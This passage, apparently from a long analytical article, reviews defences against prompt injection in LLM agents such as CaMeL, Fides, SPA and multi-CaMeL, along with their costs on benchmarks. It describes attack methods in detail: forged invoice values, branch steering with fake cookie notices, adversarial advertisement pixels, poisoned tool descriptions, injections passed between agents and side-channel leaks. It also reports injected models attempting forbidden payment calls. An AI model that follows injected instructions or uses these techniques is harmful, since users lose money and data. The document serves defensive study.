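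Ordinary code enforces some of the limits. When the model writes a web address, the agent can open it only if the address is public and already known, which should stop the agent from visiting an address that contains a stolen memo. The agent must ask for confirmation before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banks. It also needs permission before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives.

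For payments and messages, Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" and either get the user's permission or have the user complete the step. In the plumber's case, that pause may be the only protection for the 900 pounds, because the bank is a relevant origin and the critic may approve the transfer. A classifier also checks every page for injections while the planner works, but Parker acknowledges that it can't catch everything.

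By August 2026, Berschadski was describing the same combination of critic, origin limits and human approval to companies, and claiming that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Neither he nor Parker gives an attack success rate for Chrome with or without the critic, so outsiders can't tell how much the critic adds to the hardened model.

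## Can useful work be planned without seeing the data?

Chrome's planner reads web pages before it decides what to click, whereas CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before anything reads them. Which arrangement serves users better depends mostly on how often a request contains enough information to plan the work. If it usually does, isolating the planner requires some extra computation and causes a few tasks to fail. Otherwise, an agent with an isolated planner will fail at much of what people want agents to do, even if it resists attacks well.

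### From fixed steps to steps in an e-mail

Some tasks have fixed steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AgentDojo user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". As with the plumber's invoice, the planner can write every step without opening the file.

Other tasks branch in ways the planner can predict. Suppose a user asks a computer-operating agent for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner has no access to the screen, but it can write steps for each case, depending on whether a browser is open, whether it shows a weather site and whether a cookie notice covers the page. The agent then follows the branch that matches the screen, and nothing on the screen can add a new branch.

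In a data-dependent task, such as "do what this e-mail asks", the steps are in the untrusted data, so a planner isolated from that data can write little more than "open the e-mail". Foerster and colleagues argue for isolation but accept this as a fundamental limitation.

A planner can handle some data-dependent tasks by writing a branch for each case it expects. If the user's manager only sends meeting requests, expense forms and documents to review, the planner can write three branches, and a quarantined model can classify each e-mail as one of the three. But an attacker can trigger any of these branches with the right e-mail. If there were enough branches to cover anything the manager might ask, an attacker would have nearly as much choice of actions as with an undivided agent.

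Costa and colleagues built a taxonomy of tasks to compare how much security each planner design gains with how much usefulness it loses. Benchmarks differ greatly in their mix of tasks, so a design that seems to lose little usefulness on one benchmark can seem useless on another.

### CaMeL's cost on AgentDojo

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 as its model, while the undefended agent completed 84%. Planning before seeing the data therefore preserved about nine-tenths of the useful work on this benchmark.

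*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how many tokens different defences used with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, the highest total of any defence compared. A simpler defence, which cleans tool results before the model reads them, used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent and 2.67 times as many output tokens.

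CaMeL also needs preparation that an ordinary agent doesn't. An ordinary agent calls a search tool and sees what comes back. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result before the tool runs, so it must know whether the tool returns a list of messages, a table or a single piece of text. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify this format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports having to add it to every description to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's developers had done. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a company's own twenty tools, but less so for web pages, whose owners can change the layout at any time.

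The 77% is weak evidence about data-dependent work, because AgentDojo contains so little of it. Li and colleagues count only six tasks out of 97 that require the agent to plan as it goes, so a design that failed all six and completed everything else would still score 94%. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a more flexible defence of the same name, separately tests agents on six such tasks. The undefended agent completed 25.7% of them, DRIFT 17.8% and CaMeL none.

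### Planning for an unseen screen

Planning in advance seems difficult for an agent that operates a screen. Such an agent normally takes a screenshot after every action and uses it to choose the next one. A click at given coordinates may log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is displayed there, whereas a call to an e-mail tool means the same thing each time.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this work anyway. They reasoned that a planner can predict most of the situations that matter, even though nobody can predict the exact contents of a screen. Their planner never sees the screen and writes a complete program in advance. The program follows a method they call NOVA, in which it observes, verifies and then acts.

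For the Manchester forecast, the program first asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. Another quarantined model then compares the description with a hypothesis, such as "a weather website is open", and answers OK, fail or unknown. The interpreter selects the branch written for that answer. If the site is open, the program asks the vision model for the coordinates of the search box, clicks there and checks whether the screen has changed. If nothing has changed, it can try a different description of the box, or search the page's underlying structure instead of the picture. The planner's instructions contain common routines, such as dismissing a cookie notice, so the planner doesn't have to invent them for each task.

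The resulting programs are long. The table gives averages per plan.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use without NOVA | Computer use with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt. In AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter. With NOVA, 9% do, and nearly all the rest depend on something the agent observes or on whether an action worked.

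Foerster and colleagues tested the method on 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. A small vision model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, could solve all 60 without isolation. Within three attempts, the isolated agent solved 58.3% of them with NOVA and 18.3% without it. The planner could not see the data in either version, so the 40-point difference came entirely from better planning. Many of the failures without NOVA were therefore due to a lack of foresight, which better instructions can supply.

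The choice of planner also mattered more than the choice of vision model. Three very different vision models solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks, the best of nine planners solved 12 and the weakest solved 4. If this pattern holds, isolated agents should become more useful as planners improve, without any change to the protection.

On those 17 tasks, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and a version built on Fides used 29.6 times as many, because its planner runs at every step and rereads the whole history each time. Within five attempts, the CaMeL version completed 65.0% of the 60 tasks and the Fides version completed 66.7%. To reach that rate with Fides, the researchers had to give its planner yes-or-no answers about the screen and limit the number of questions.

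The difference in money is larger than the figure of 1.88 indicates. The undefended agent ran on a small model on the researchers' own machines, while the isolated one also used GPT-5 as its planner, at OpenAI's prices. With up to five attempts per task, the 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides. CaMeL's output tokens rose about 35-fold because the planner has to write out every fallback.

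### What "57%" measures

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from a test on 109 OSWorld tasks. The isolated agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its vision model, solved 62 of them within five attempts. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes an oracle that can pick out the successful attempt. The agent solved 31 tasks (28.4%) on the first attempt, 26 more on the second and third, and five more on the last two.

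The 109 tasks are those Claude had solved without isolation in one attempt of at most 15 steps, so the undefended score on this set is 100% by construction. This somewhat disadvantages the isolated agent, because Claude must have solved some of the tasks partly by luck and wouldn't solve all 109 again. The set also excludes any task that only the isolated agent could have solved. But the step limit favours isolation by excluding longer tasks. Claude scored 37.7% on OSWorld here, compared with its published score of 58.1% with up to 50 steps, so the 57% is measured against a lower baseline.

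Making five attempts is also less useful outside a benchmark, because nobody resets the computer between attempts. If an agent tries five times to pay a plumber, three of the attempts may succeed, and the user will have paid three times. Foerster and colleagues suggest merging several plans into one larger plan, which could avoid repeated payments if the merged plan checks whether an earlier branch has already paid.

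The paper's other main claim is that isolation improved a small model's results by up to 19%. UI-TARS scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with isolation, but the first figure comes from one attempt and the second from the best of three. Both figures also include 30 tasks that software can't score and OSWorld counts as successes.

| | Attempts | Solved, of 339 scorable tasks | Score with the 30 automatic successes |
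|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone | 1 | 60 | 24.4% |
| With isolation | 1 | 51 | 22.0% |
| With isolation | 3 | 77 | 29.0% |

With one attempt each, the isolated version no longer shows an improvement and completes nine fewer of the 60 tasks. The comparison is still uneven, because the isolated version had a separate model to write its plans. But the loss is much smaller than one would expect if computer use required a planner that watches the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that such tasks often depend less on data than they appear to, and this comparison supports that conclusion better than the 57% does.

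Their tests used no policies on data flow, so these figures cover only the effect of fixing the control flow in advance. An attacker can still steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to measure what AgentDojo leaves out. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software development on GitHub and daily life, and they wrote each one so that the agent has to revise its plan along the way. An average task takes 7.1 steps across three applications, about twice as many steps as in AgentDojo.

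Every task also includes an instruction in outside data that the agent should follow. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and the shop may then e-mail a one-time passcode. An agent that ignores every outside instruction can't buy anything there.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
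|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 0 | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, but an agent that did nothing would too. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero scores for task completion to its fixed program, which can't respond to what the agent finds.

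Progent's losses are more surprising, because it leaves the agent free to plan and lets the policy change during the task. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policy model struggled to choose the right permissions from AgentDyn's larger set of tools (33 on average, compared with AgentDojo's 20). The mistakes accumulated over long tasks until Progent was blocking nearly every useful tool. Writing a policy apparently requires much the same foresight as planning.

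DRIFT writes a plan and a set of constraints at the start, then uses a second component to judge departures from them. With the three commercial models, it completed 56% to 71% as many tasks as the undefended agent. Hao Li led the work on both DRIFT and AgentDyn, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

The zeros may reflect CaMeL's current implementation more than a general limit of planning first. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 12 leave the action open, while 30 leave open a parameter, such as a recipient or an amount, and 18 are fully specified. These counts don't contradict Li and colleagues, because a fully specified request can still run into an unexpected login page. But login pages and passcodes are routine obstacles, like cookie notices, and a planner could learn to write branches for them as Foerster and colleagues'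 planner did. Li and colleagues used CaMeL's published code, so their test doesn't show what such a planner would achieve.

CaMeL also takes work to set up for new tools, which could explain some of the zeros. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn runs because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. If the planner in Li and colleagues' test also lacked descriptions of what the tools return, it would have had trouble with even the simplest task.

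AgentDyn provides some of the best evidence for using a single agent. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and Li and colleagues consider it much more practical than the other defences. Its base model completed only 10%, so something besides resistance to injection probably explains part of Meta SecAlign's score. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. An agent that obeys one attack in eleven shouldn't have access to a bank account, especially since Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

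### Asking the user

Agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told all of them to finish without asking. This made the scores comparable, but an isolated agent could no longer handle "do what this e-mail asks" in the obvious way, by showing the user the e-mail.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by researchers mostly at Microsoft, presents an agent called Prudentia that is built around such questions. Suppose a colleague e-mails a list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. In Fides, reading the e-mail makes the planner's context untrusted, so the user has to approve ten calls. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the e-mail before the planner reads it. Once the user does, the software relabels the text as trusted, and the agent completes all ten tasks without asking again.

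The Microsoft researchers concede that strict checks can reduce the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they object to how people usually measure this loss. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask users to approve many actions, yet benchmarks score an undefended agent as if someone had approved everything, and an isolated agent as if nobody were available. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* questions:

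TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with at most *k* questions) / (number of tasks)

Earlier studies compared TCR@0 for the isolated agent with TCR@∞ for the undefended one. If the undefended agent also had to ask before every consequential action that might be unsafe, simple label checks would reduce the number of questions on AgentDojo by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides with no questions allowed, and reduced the total number of questions by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a web-task benchmark with no data-dependent tasks, Prudentia needed no questions.

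These results assume that nobody is attacking and that the user approves every action a successful task needs. They show that Prudentia asks for approval less often, but they don't measure how well people answer. One endorsement can allow ten actions, so if an attacker has added an item to the list, a user who skims it approves that item too. Asking about each action separately would give the user another chance to notice the added item, but the repeated questions could also make the user stop paying attention.

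Another compromise is to check the agent's calls against the isolated plan without requiring the agent to follow it exactly. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), an ordinary agent reads everything and chooses its own actions. A separate planner, which is given only the request and the tool descriptions, lists the calls it expects. The software blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

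When the software required an exact match, it blocked 27% of legitimate cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "lastweek" for "last_week". With the reviewing model, these errors fell to 1.0% and 3.3%, and still no attack succeeded. But the reviewer also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which an attacker may have influenced. The benchmark's tasks take a single step, so it doesn't test work in which later steps depend on what the agent reads. Like a fixed plan, PlanGuard would block any tool that becomes necessary only after the agent has read something.

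### Errors in a chain of components

Dividing an agent also adds places where a task can fail. Suppose a task passes through a planner, a quarantined model, a policy check and a model that writes the answer, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nothing catches them, the whole task succeeds in

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81% of cases. Now suppose that a check detects a share *c* of each component's errors and the component gets one more try. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the component succeeds with probability

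*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *p*

When *p* is 95% and *c* is 80%, *s* is 98.8%, and the four components together succeed in about 95% of cases. NOVA's gains came from the same mechanism. Foerster and colleagues found that its checks let the program move to a fallback, and that one error led to others without them.

The formula optimistically assumes that a second try is independent of the first. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write nearly the same plan every time, so retrying a failed task rarely helped. Checks can also be wrong, and four checks that each wrongly rejected 3% of correct work would stop more than a tenth of all tasks.

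A single agent also works through a series of steps, and if each of seven steps succeeds 95% of the time and errors aren't corrected, the whole task succeeds only about 70% of the time. But a single agent sees the result of each step and may notice that something has gone wrong, while a planner that writes everything in advance can recover only from failures that its plan covers.

### Who has adopted it

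In August 2026, a sponsored article in SC Media claimed that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. It named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and advised companies to rely on measures such as sandboxes and separate storage for passwords in the meantime.

The claim is too broad if it includes toolkits for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that the company's Agent Framework now includes Fides, which Microsoft describes as a built-in component in the framework's documentation. Once a developer turns Fides on, it hides untrusted tool results from the planner by default, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Unlike in CaMeL, the planner still chooses one step at a time and can ask to see a hidden text, though doing so makes its context untrusted.

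Microsoft calls the feature experimental, and developers have to opt in. In the announcement's main example, an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, Microsoft switches the hiding off, so the agent reads the reports directly and only the label check can stop an injected instruction from reaching the tools. Microsoft acknowledges that hiding the text gives stronger protection, but hiding it requires a second model call and leaves the agent working from summaries.

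GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, takes a more limited approach. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an experimental setting checks labels before certain GitHub actions. The setting doesn't yet cover all tools, and it doesn't isolate the planner, so it doesn't contradict the article's claim about Copilot.

Labelling may slow adoption as much as the loss of useful tasks does. To connect a new set of tools through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from its inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. Agent Framework treats a tool that the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should refuse access by default. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.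 It also advises them to keep using ordinary tool calls for prototypes, agents whose data all comes from one trusted source, and agents that can do no worse than give a wrong answer.

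## What an attacker can still do when the plan is fixed

Fixing the plan in advance rules out some tasks but gives the agent control-flow integrity, which means outside text cannot add or reorder tool calls. Foerster and colleagues stress that this holds whatever technique the attacker uses. But outside text can still affect the values in the calls, the branch the program takes and whatever the agent writes.

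AgentDojo's banking tests combine 16 user tasks with nine injections to make 144 pairs. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the attack in 97 of these pairs needs a tool call or a file that a program for the user's task would never contain, as when the user wants a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a transfer. A fixed plan generally stops these attacks without any policy. In the other 47 pairs, the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs.

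Most attacks on those 47 pairs failed anyway. With CaMeL's policies switched off, attacks on one model failed in 138 of 141 runs. However, AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, so its injections weren't designed to exploit a program whose steps the attacker could guess.

A plan can also be so broad that fixing it achieves little. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which actions the program took. With the policies off, two attacks that a fixed plan should have stopped succeeded, even though the program followed its plan.

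The guarantee also depends on the planner's input containing no malicious text. Planners read descriptions of the available tools, and outsiders may have written some of those descriptions. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a user asks to transfer 5,000 dollars between two accounts, and a backup tool's poisoned description leads the planner to add an e-mail step. The attack works even though the plan never uses the backup tool.

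*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) offers a mode that hides these descriptions. A model lists the capabilities the request needs, the planner writes its plan in terms of those capabilities, and a later step matches them to installed tools. The agent stops if this step finds no match, and such failures are the main limit on the mode's usefulness.

### False values in permitted calls

With the forged plumber's invoice, the attacker changes only a value in a call the user asked for. Gong and Deng distinguish such attacks from those that call a tool the user never wanted. In their example of the first kind, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and an injection makes it delete a system folder instead.

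The attacker may not need to write an instruction. *PIPES* (2026) studies attackers who control one part of a tool's response, such as a merchant's product data or the body of an e-mail, while the rest is genuine. Restricting the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer helps only a little, because the attacker's account number has the same format as the intended payee's.

A false value can also cause harm later. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember the details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent keeps its notes as plain text, nothing on Tuesday shows that the account number came from an outsider. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its information-flow label and shows later planners only a description of the result. The program retrieves the value and its label together, so the label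 check applies on Tuesday as on Monday.

With this check, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. But the agent completed far fewer tasks, 29.0% instead of 53.0% on AgentDojo and 35.3% instead of 62.5% on the multi-request version, mostly because the check rejected plans that used outside data in consequential actions, such as paying a bill. Hiding the stored values wasn't the main reason, since later requests still retrieved the item they needed in 89.9% of cases.

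CaMeL's policies similarly reduce the number of tasks it completes. In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. Randori, the agent built for that paper, recovers most of this loss through endorsement. Its planner can specify in the program that a certain value will count as trusted, before anything reads outside data. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong.

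Both involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't do the user's task either. The CaMeL paper had reported the same case among its own system's failures and placed it outside its threat model.

Labels don't distinguish a genuine payment request from a forged one when both come from outside, so somebody has to check the request independently, such as by calling the plumber on a known telephone number. This takes a few minutes for each new payee, which seems reasonable for a payment but not for every value an agent handles. Asking the user to confirm is quicker, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can then target the user's judgment.

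### Branch steering

Suppose the user says, "Pay the plumber if he has finished, and otherwise ask him for a date." The planner writes both branches, and a quarantined model reads the mailbox to see which applies. A false message that the job is finished makes the program pay the plumber. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, where false observations send a program down a branch its planner wrote for a different situation.

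The researchers demonstrated this on their screen-operating agent by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Almost every browsing plan includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and dismisses it. The vision model returned the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked on it and arrived at a site the attacker controlled. Every action was in the plan, but the planner hadn't seen the page, so it couldn't specify which notice to expect.

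CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to this kind of work because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried adding redundant checks. In one, another model compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure. In a stronger version, a model from a different developer also inspected the screenshot.

| Check | Fake notices flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Cost of 17 tasks |
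|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | $5.40 |
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | $11.57 |
| Page structure and screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | $18.37 |

The lower detection rate with the screenshot may be due to the more capable advertisements that check faced, which can carry their own page code. Ten runs are also too few for a precise rate. Still, a check that misses about half of the attacks gives weak protection, and the one with the screenshot raised the agent's total token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

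The checkers had instructions to look only for manipulated advertisements, but all but one of their false alarms were genuine cookie notices that they flagged as fake. Foerster and colleagues conclude that a narrow check misses other kinds of manipulation, while a broader one blocks too much legitimate work.

The researchers also altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model clicked on the page of a particular drug instead of a database of natural products, and output a plausible reason for the click. This attack got past both checks, even when the researchers tuned them to put security well ahead of usefulness. It required access to the vision model's internals, which an attacker has if the model is openly available, as this one was.

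More specific plans may help more than extra checkers. In some runs the fake notice failed because the plan looked only for buttons, which a simple image advertisement can't contain. Limiting the plan to buttons adds almost no overhead, but an advertisement with its own page code can include buttons.

### Harmful text

A poisoned document can make the agent write a misleading summary without causing any forbidden tool calls. If a user asks for a comparison of three plumbers' quotations, one plumber could plant text that makes the quarantined model describe the other two as unlicensed. The program would still read the three files and display a summary, as planned. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such harms from their goals, and expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

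Injected text can also harm someone other than the user. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan whose second step sends an e-mail to a chief executive. The agent sends the e-mail to the right person, as planned, but a compromised tool result has put a phishing attempt in the body. Fides can enforce a label policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text, and such a policy would let this e-mail through.

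Benchmark results provide little information about this route. One AgentDojo attack tries to promote a hotel through its reviews. The benchmark searches the agent's answer for a certain phrase, so CaMeL failed the test just by quoting the reviews word for word. Progent and CapLite exclude attacks of this kind from their counts, so a reported attack success rate near zero doesn't mean that users can rely on what the agent tells them.

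Del Rosario and colleagues recommend filtering the agent's output and having a person approve sensitive messages. A filter can catch a suspicious link, but it can't verify that a plumber is licensed. A stricter defense is to accept only typed fields from each document, such as a price and a date, and let ordinary code build the comparison. This prevents the attacker from making false claims about his rivals, though he can still misstate his own price. The user also loses whatever they hoped to learn from the rest of the text.

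### Side channels

A program can reveal a private fact without sending it to anyone. If a plan orders a part only when the user's bank balance is above 1,000 pounds, the supplier learns something about the balance. Leaks like this, where someone can infer private information from whether a step ran or failed, are called side channels.

CaMeL can block the simplest version, because a call inside a branch that depends on a secret inherits the secret's tag. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their system, one through an indirect dependency and the other through an error that the attacker provokes.

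*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a further leak in the software around CaMeL's interpreter. When a policy refuses a call, an ordinary loop that doesn't track tags can start another attempt. Whether the policy refuses may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. A single answer is usually tolerable, but the loop allows many. Each well-chosen answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty are enough to identify a balance of up to about a million pounds to the nearest pound.

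Agents that plan as they go have a similar weakness. *Causality Laundering* (2026) considers an agent that learns when the policy check denies a call, and treats the denial as a signal the attacker can exploit. Progent's error messages reveal denials in this way, but they also help an uncompromised agent try a different call.

SPA avoids the feedback by calling the planner once per request and never sending it refusals or results, but a harmless mistake in the plan then ends the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* instead offers a programming language with a machine-checked proof that secrets can't affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. Anyone who restarts failed programs must therefore still limit the number of attempts. Randori was at a disadvantage against CaMeL because models had been trained on Python, which CaMeL uses, but none had been trained on this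 language.

For most users, side channels are probably a smaller worry than forged invoices. CaMeL's planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so the attacker can't tell it to write a program that leaks data through a side channel. He has to find a user whose own request leads the planner to write one.

### Injections that cross between agents

Companies increasingly use systems in which one agent delegates tasks to specialist agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not make the combined system safe.

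In the paper's demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent, has a quarantined model summarise them, and passes the summary to a notification agent with an instruction to send it. An attacker has planted a request in the database to e-mail the records to an outside address.

The injection doesn't change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, because neither planner reads the records. But the notification agent treats the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so its planner trusts the injected text and adds a step that e-mails the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Willison noted the same weakness in his dual-LLM pattern, where a user might paste an attacker's text into a request. Here, another agent passes on the text instead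 of the user.

The paper proves that any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool is vulnerable to some request if the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool and return results to their callers.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration, without data-flow policies. The table gives the attack success rates.

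| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all successful attacks, and those that remained were all boundary laundering. The 0.2% success rate may understate the danger, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the boundary between them.

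The repair, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents. One carries the instruction, which the receiving planner reads. The other carries values from tools, and the planner is given only their names. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they pass between agents.

Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself rather than the repair. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair reduced it by another 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The difference between the repaired and unrepaired versions was small enough to be due to chance.

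Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent, not agents that share a memory or message each other freely. It has the same gaps as CaMeL in tracking indirect influence. The tests used no data-flow policies, so they don't show whether it would stop a forged account number. An attacker can also still steer which branch of the plan runs.

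### How much weaker the attacker becomes

Defenders of fixed plans reply that an attacker limited to actions the user's request called for is far less dangerous than one who can give the agent orders. Foerster and colleagues support this by listing what a screen-operating agent's plan must contain before an attacker can achieve various goals.

| Attacker's goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to a malicious site | One false answer during a routine step |
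| Make the task fail | One false answer almost anywhere |
| Redirect money | A plan that already submits a payment, at least two consistent false answers, and a user who is logged in |
| Steal data | A plan that reads the data and then sends something, with false answers at both steps |
| Add a new action | Impossible |

This reply is convincing whenever the user's task has nothing to do with the attacker's goal. If an undivided agent has access to a bank account, the right injection on a page it reads while checking the weather can make it send a payment. With a fixed plan, the weather program contains no payment, so the attacker must find a user whose task includes one. This also makes it much less worthwhile to plant an injection on a popular page in the hope of catching any agent that reads it.

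The reply is much weaker when the user does ask for a payment. Foerster and colleagues' attacker needs two false answers because a screen agent locates the recipient field and the confirmation button separately. The plumber's customer has an agent with a payment tool, so the attacker only needs to alter one number in one document. He also doesn't have to guess when a payment will happen, because he has access to the plumber's mailbox and can see when the bill goes out. The fixed plan limits him to one payment, but he can choose the amount unless a policy caps it.

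## Who writes the policy, and does it express the user's authority?

A policy that caps the plumber's bill at 200 pounds keeps the attacker from taking 900, but somebody has to choose the cap. Critics of separation say that it only moves the hard part of the problem into writing the policy. Ordinary code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one, so whoever writes the rules has to judge what this user wants done with this money, which designers wouldn't leave to the model. The code also relies on trust labels and can't detect when a label is wrong.

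### Access to a tool and authority for a payment

An agent that pays bills needs the payment tool, but the user hasn't necessarily authorised every payment the tool can make. Software that treats access to the tool as permission for any well-formed payment turns the agent into a confused deputy.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values in a tool call against a rule about what is allowed before running the call. Developers can add this check themselves, and Stripe may apply other checks on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover.

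Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a check that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also refuses unlisted tools and amounts above a ceiling. It blocked all 48 handmade attempts to bypass it and allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten is too few to show that it would rarely block legitimate calls.

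A companion test of 27 models included injections that presented the forbidden call as part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the call 60.3% of the time on average, and flagship models 18.9%. The missing check therefore matters most for the models companies are likely to choose for routine, high-volume work.

ScopeGate's approved list, like any other, would allow a payment nobody had requested if it went to a verified account. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) try to tie each call to the user's request. Their system, IntentCap, sorts an agent's inputs by four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and whatever the agent finds while working. Each field of a call may take its value from only one of these sources.

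In one example, a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to save their tables as spreadsheets and open one issue (a task entry) in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the spreadsheets and the text of the issue, but only the user may name the repository. If hidden text in a PDF leads the agent to try an attacker's repository instead, ordinary code looks for that repository's name in the user's request, doesn't find it and blocks the call. The rule also catches accidents, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

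Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. The protection evidently comes from knowing where each value originated, and the checker adds little without that. The evaluation is preliminary and used recorded events rather than an attacker who adapts.

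As with CapLite, the agent can't take the account number from the plumber's invoice unless the user allows it, and that permission would also let the agent take one from the forged invoice.

### Developers, users and models as authors

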